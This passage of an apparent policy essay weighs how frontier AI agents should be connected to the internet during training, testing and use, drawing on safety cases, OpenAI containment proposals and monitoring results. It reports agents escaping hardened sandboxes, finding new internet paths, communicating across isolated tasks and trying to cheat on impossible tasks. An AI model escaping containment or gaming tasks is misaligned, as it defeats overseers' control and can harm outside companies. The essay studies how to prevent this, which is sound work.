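The law gives outsiders little say before such a system is connected. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but even a prompt report would come after the harm. By 25 August no European authority had said publicly that it had received a report about any of these cases, according to TNW, and regulators had not yet decided whether the cases met the definition of a serious incident.

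### A safety case before training

Developers could instead be required to show in advance that a connection, or the barrier replacing it, is safe enough. They could do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries, where operators set out their claims and the evidence for each.

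OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes making this kind of argument at an earlier stage. It says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with the most advanced models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

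The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes proposed guidelines for alignment, containment and monitoring. Under these, developers should avoid rewarding hacks and should track how often models recognise tests, with thresholds that block a run. After a safety analysis, they should use checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) to attack their own sandboxes. They should also attack every service the model could access, including the cache of web pages. Monitors should be able to pause a run automatically, and developers should store the agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them.

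Containment is hard to establish by testing. Even if 3,000 independent escape attempts all fail, the developer can only be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, and 100,000 attempts could still produce nearly 100 escapes. The model also keeps changing, which is why OpenAI wants to repeat the attacks with new checkpoints. To make a safety case, the developer would need to explain why an escape from one layer would not reach the internet, since no practical number of failed attempts could show that alone.

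This evidence is still worth gathering, because it is better for a developer to discover escape routes through a deliberate attack than to learn of them from another company's security team. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published later, on 23 October, describes offline environments for training and evaluation. In deliberate attacks on this new containment, OpenAI's agents escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

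The proposal has two large gaps. It covers reinforcement learning but not use of the model by employees or customers, and OpenAI both sets the standard and applies it to itself. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that an internal advisory group may review its decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Neither is independent in the way an aviation regulator is. An outside reviewer with the power to stop a run would make the documentation much more convincing, particularly when a delay is expensive.

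### Four kinds of connection

Full isolation protects outsiders even when developers have misjudged the model. If a training run rewards sending harmful requests, those requests won't reach any outside company as long as the barrier holds. The main drawback is that the model first encounters the real internet later, perhaps while a customer is using it. An agent that has only attacked simulations may keep treating real companies as simulations.

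Stored copies of web pages let a research agent read without sending anything to anyone. But if a page is missing, an ordinary question can become impossible to answer, and impossible tasks have led OpenAI's agents to try to cheat. A cache that fetches missing pages from the internet is no longer fully offline, so it needs the same testing as the sandbox.

Supervised access lets the agent use current web pages while monitors and people watch for trouble. Some recent results are encouraging. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitors flagged the escape of 20 September within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the July attack, monitors raised the alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped.

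Some harm happens faster than people can respond. OpenAI's two 30-minute limits allow up to an hour to pass before staff must pause a run. In about that time, 15 systems installed Mythos 5's malicious package. Supervision works better if software blocks the riskiest actions and people review the rest.

Open access is the easiest to set up and the most useful for questions nobody anticipated, since no one has to list the permitted sites. But often nothing prevents an agent's bad decision from affecting a stranger's computer. A well-behaved model may make such decisions rarely, but thousands of copies working all day will still make some.

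### Training, testing and use

A live internet connection is least justified during training, when a reward can turn one lucky exploit into a habit, the model may not yet have learned to respect limits, and developers are still finding out what it can do. OpenAI now agrees, at least for its frontier models. In November, after live access during training had harmed others over the summer, it said that the responsible approach was to train these models with "no live internet access", given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

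A commenter on Hilton's post suggested this order in 2022, with no internet access during training and a connection only at deployment. The opposite order makes little sense, since disconnecting the model after training doesn't remove what it learned while connected.

In a test, the model's weights stay fixed, so it doesn't learn to repeat a bad action unless the results are later used for training. But tests of hacking ability are still unusually dangerous, because testers tell the model to attack and often switch off its safeguards. Testers could safely give a model supervised access to a few websites to see whether it can find rainfall data, but a test of whether it can break into a company should normally stay offline or be limited to targets that have agreed to take part.

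An internet connection is most useful when people are using a finished model, and they can choose to accept some of the risks. By then the model has its safeguards and developers have evidence from earlier stages, but the model will also meet hostile pages and private data that it may not have met in training. OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring during research, then more on the model's alignment and on product controls as access grows, with a safety review before each stage. Internal use by employees comes between an offline sandbox and release to millions of customers, and it lets a company introduce live access gradually and stop it quickly.

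An evolving population doesn't fit this sequence, because every generation is still in training. Its operators could freeze one program, test it and connect only that copy, with mutation and copying switched off. If the program keeps evolving after it goes online, the earlier tests will have covered only its ancestors. Models that keep learning from their users pose the same problem, so operators should retest them after each significant update before giving the new version the old one's access.
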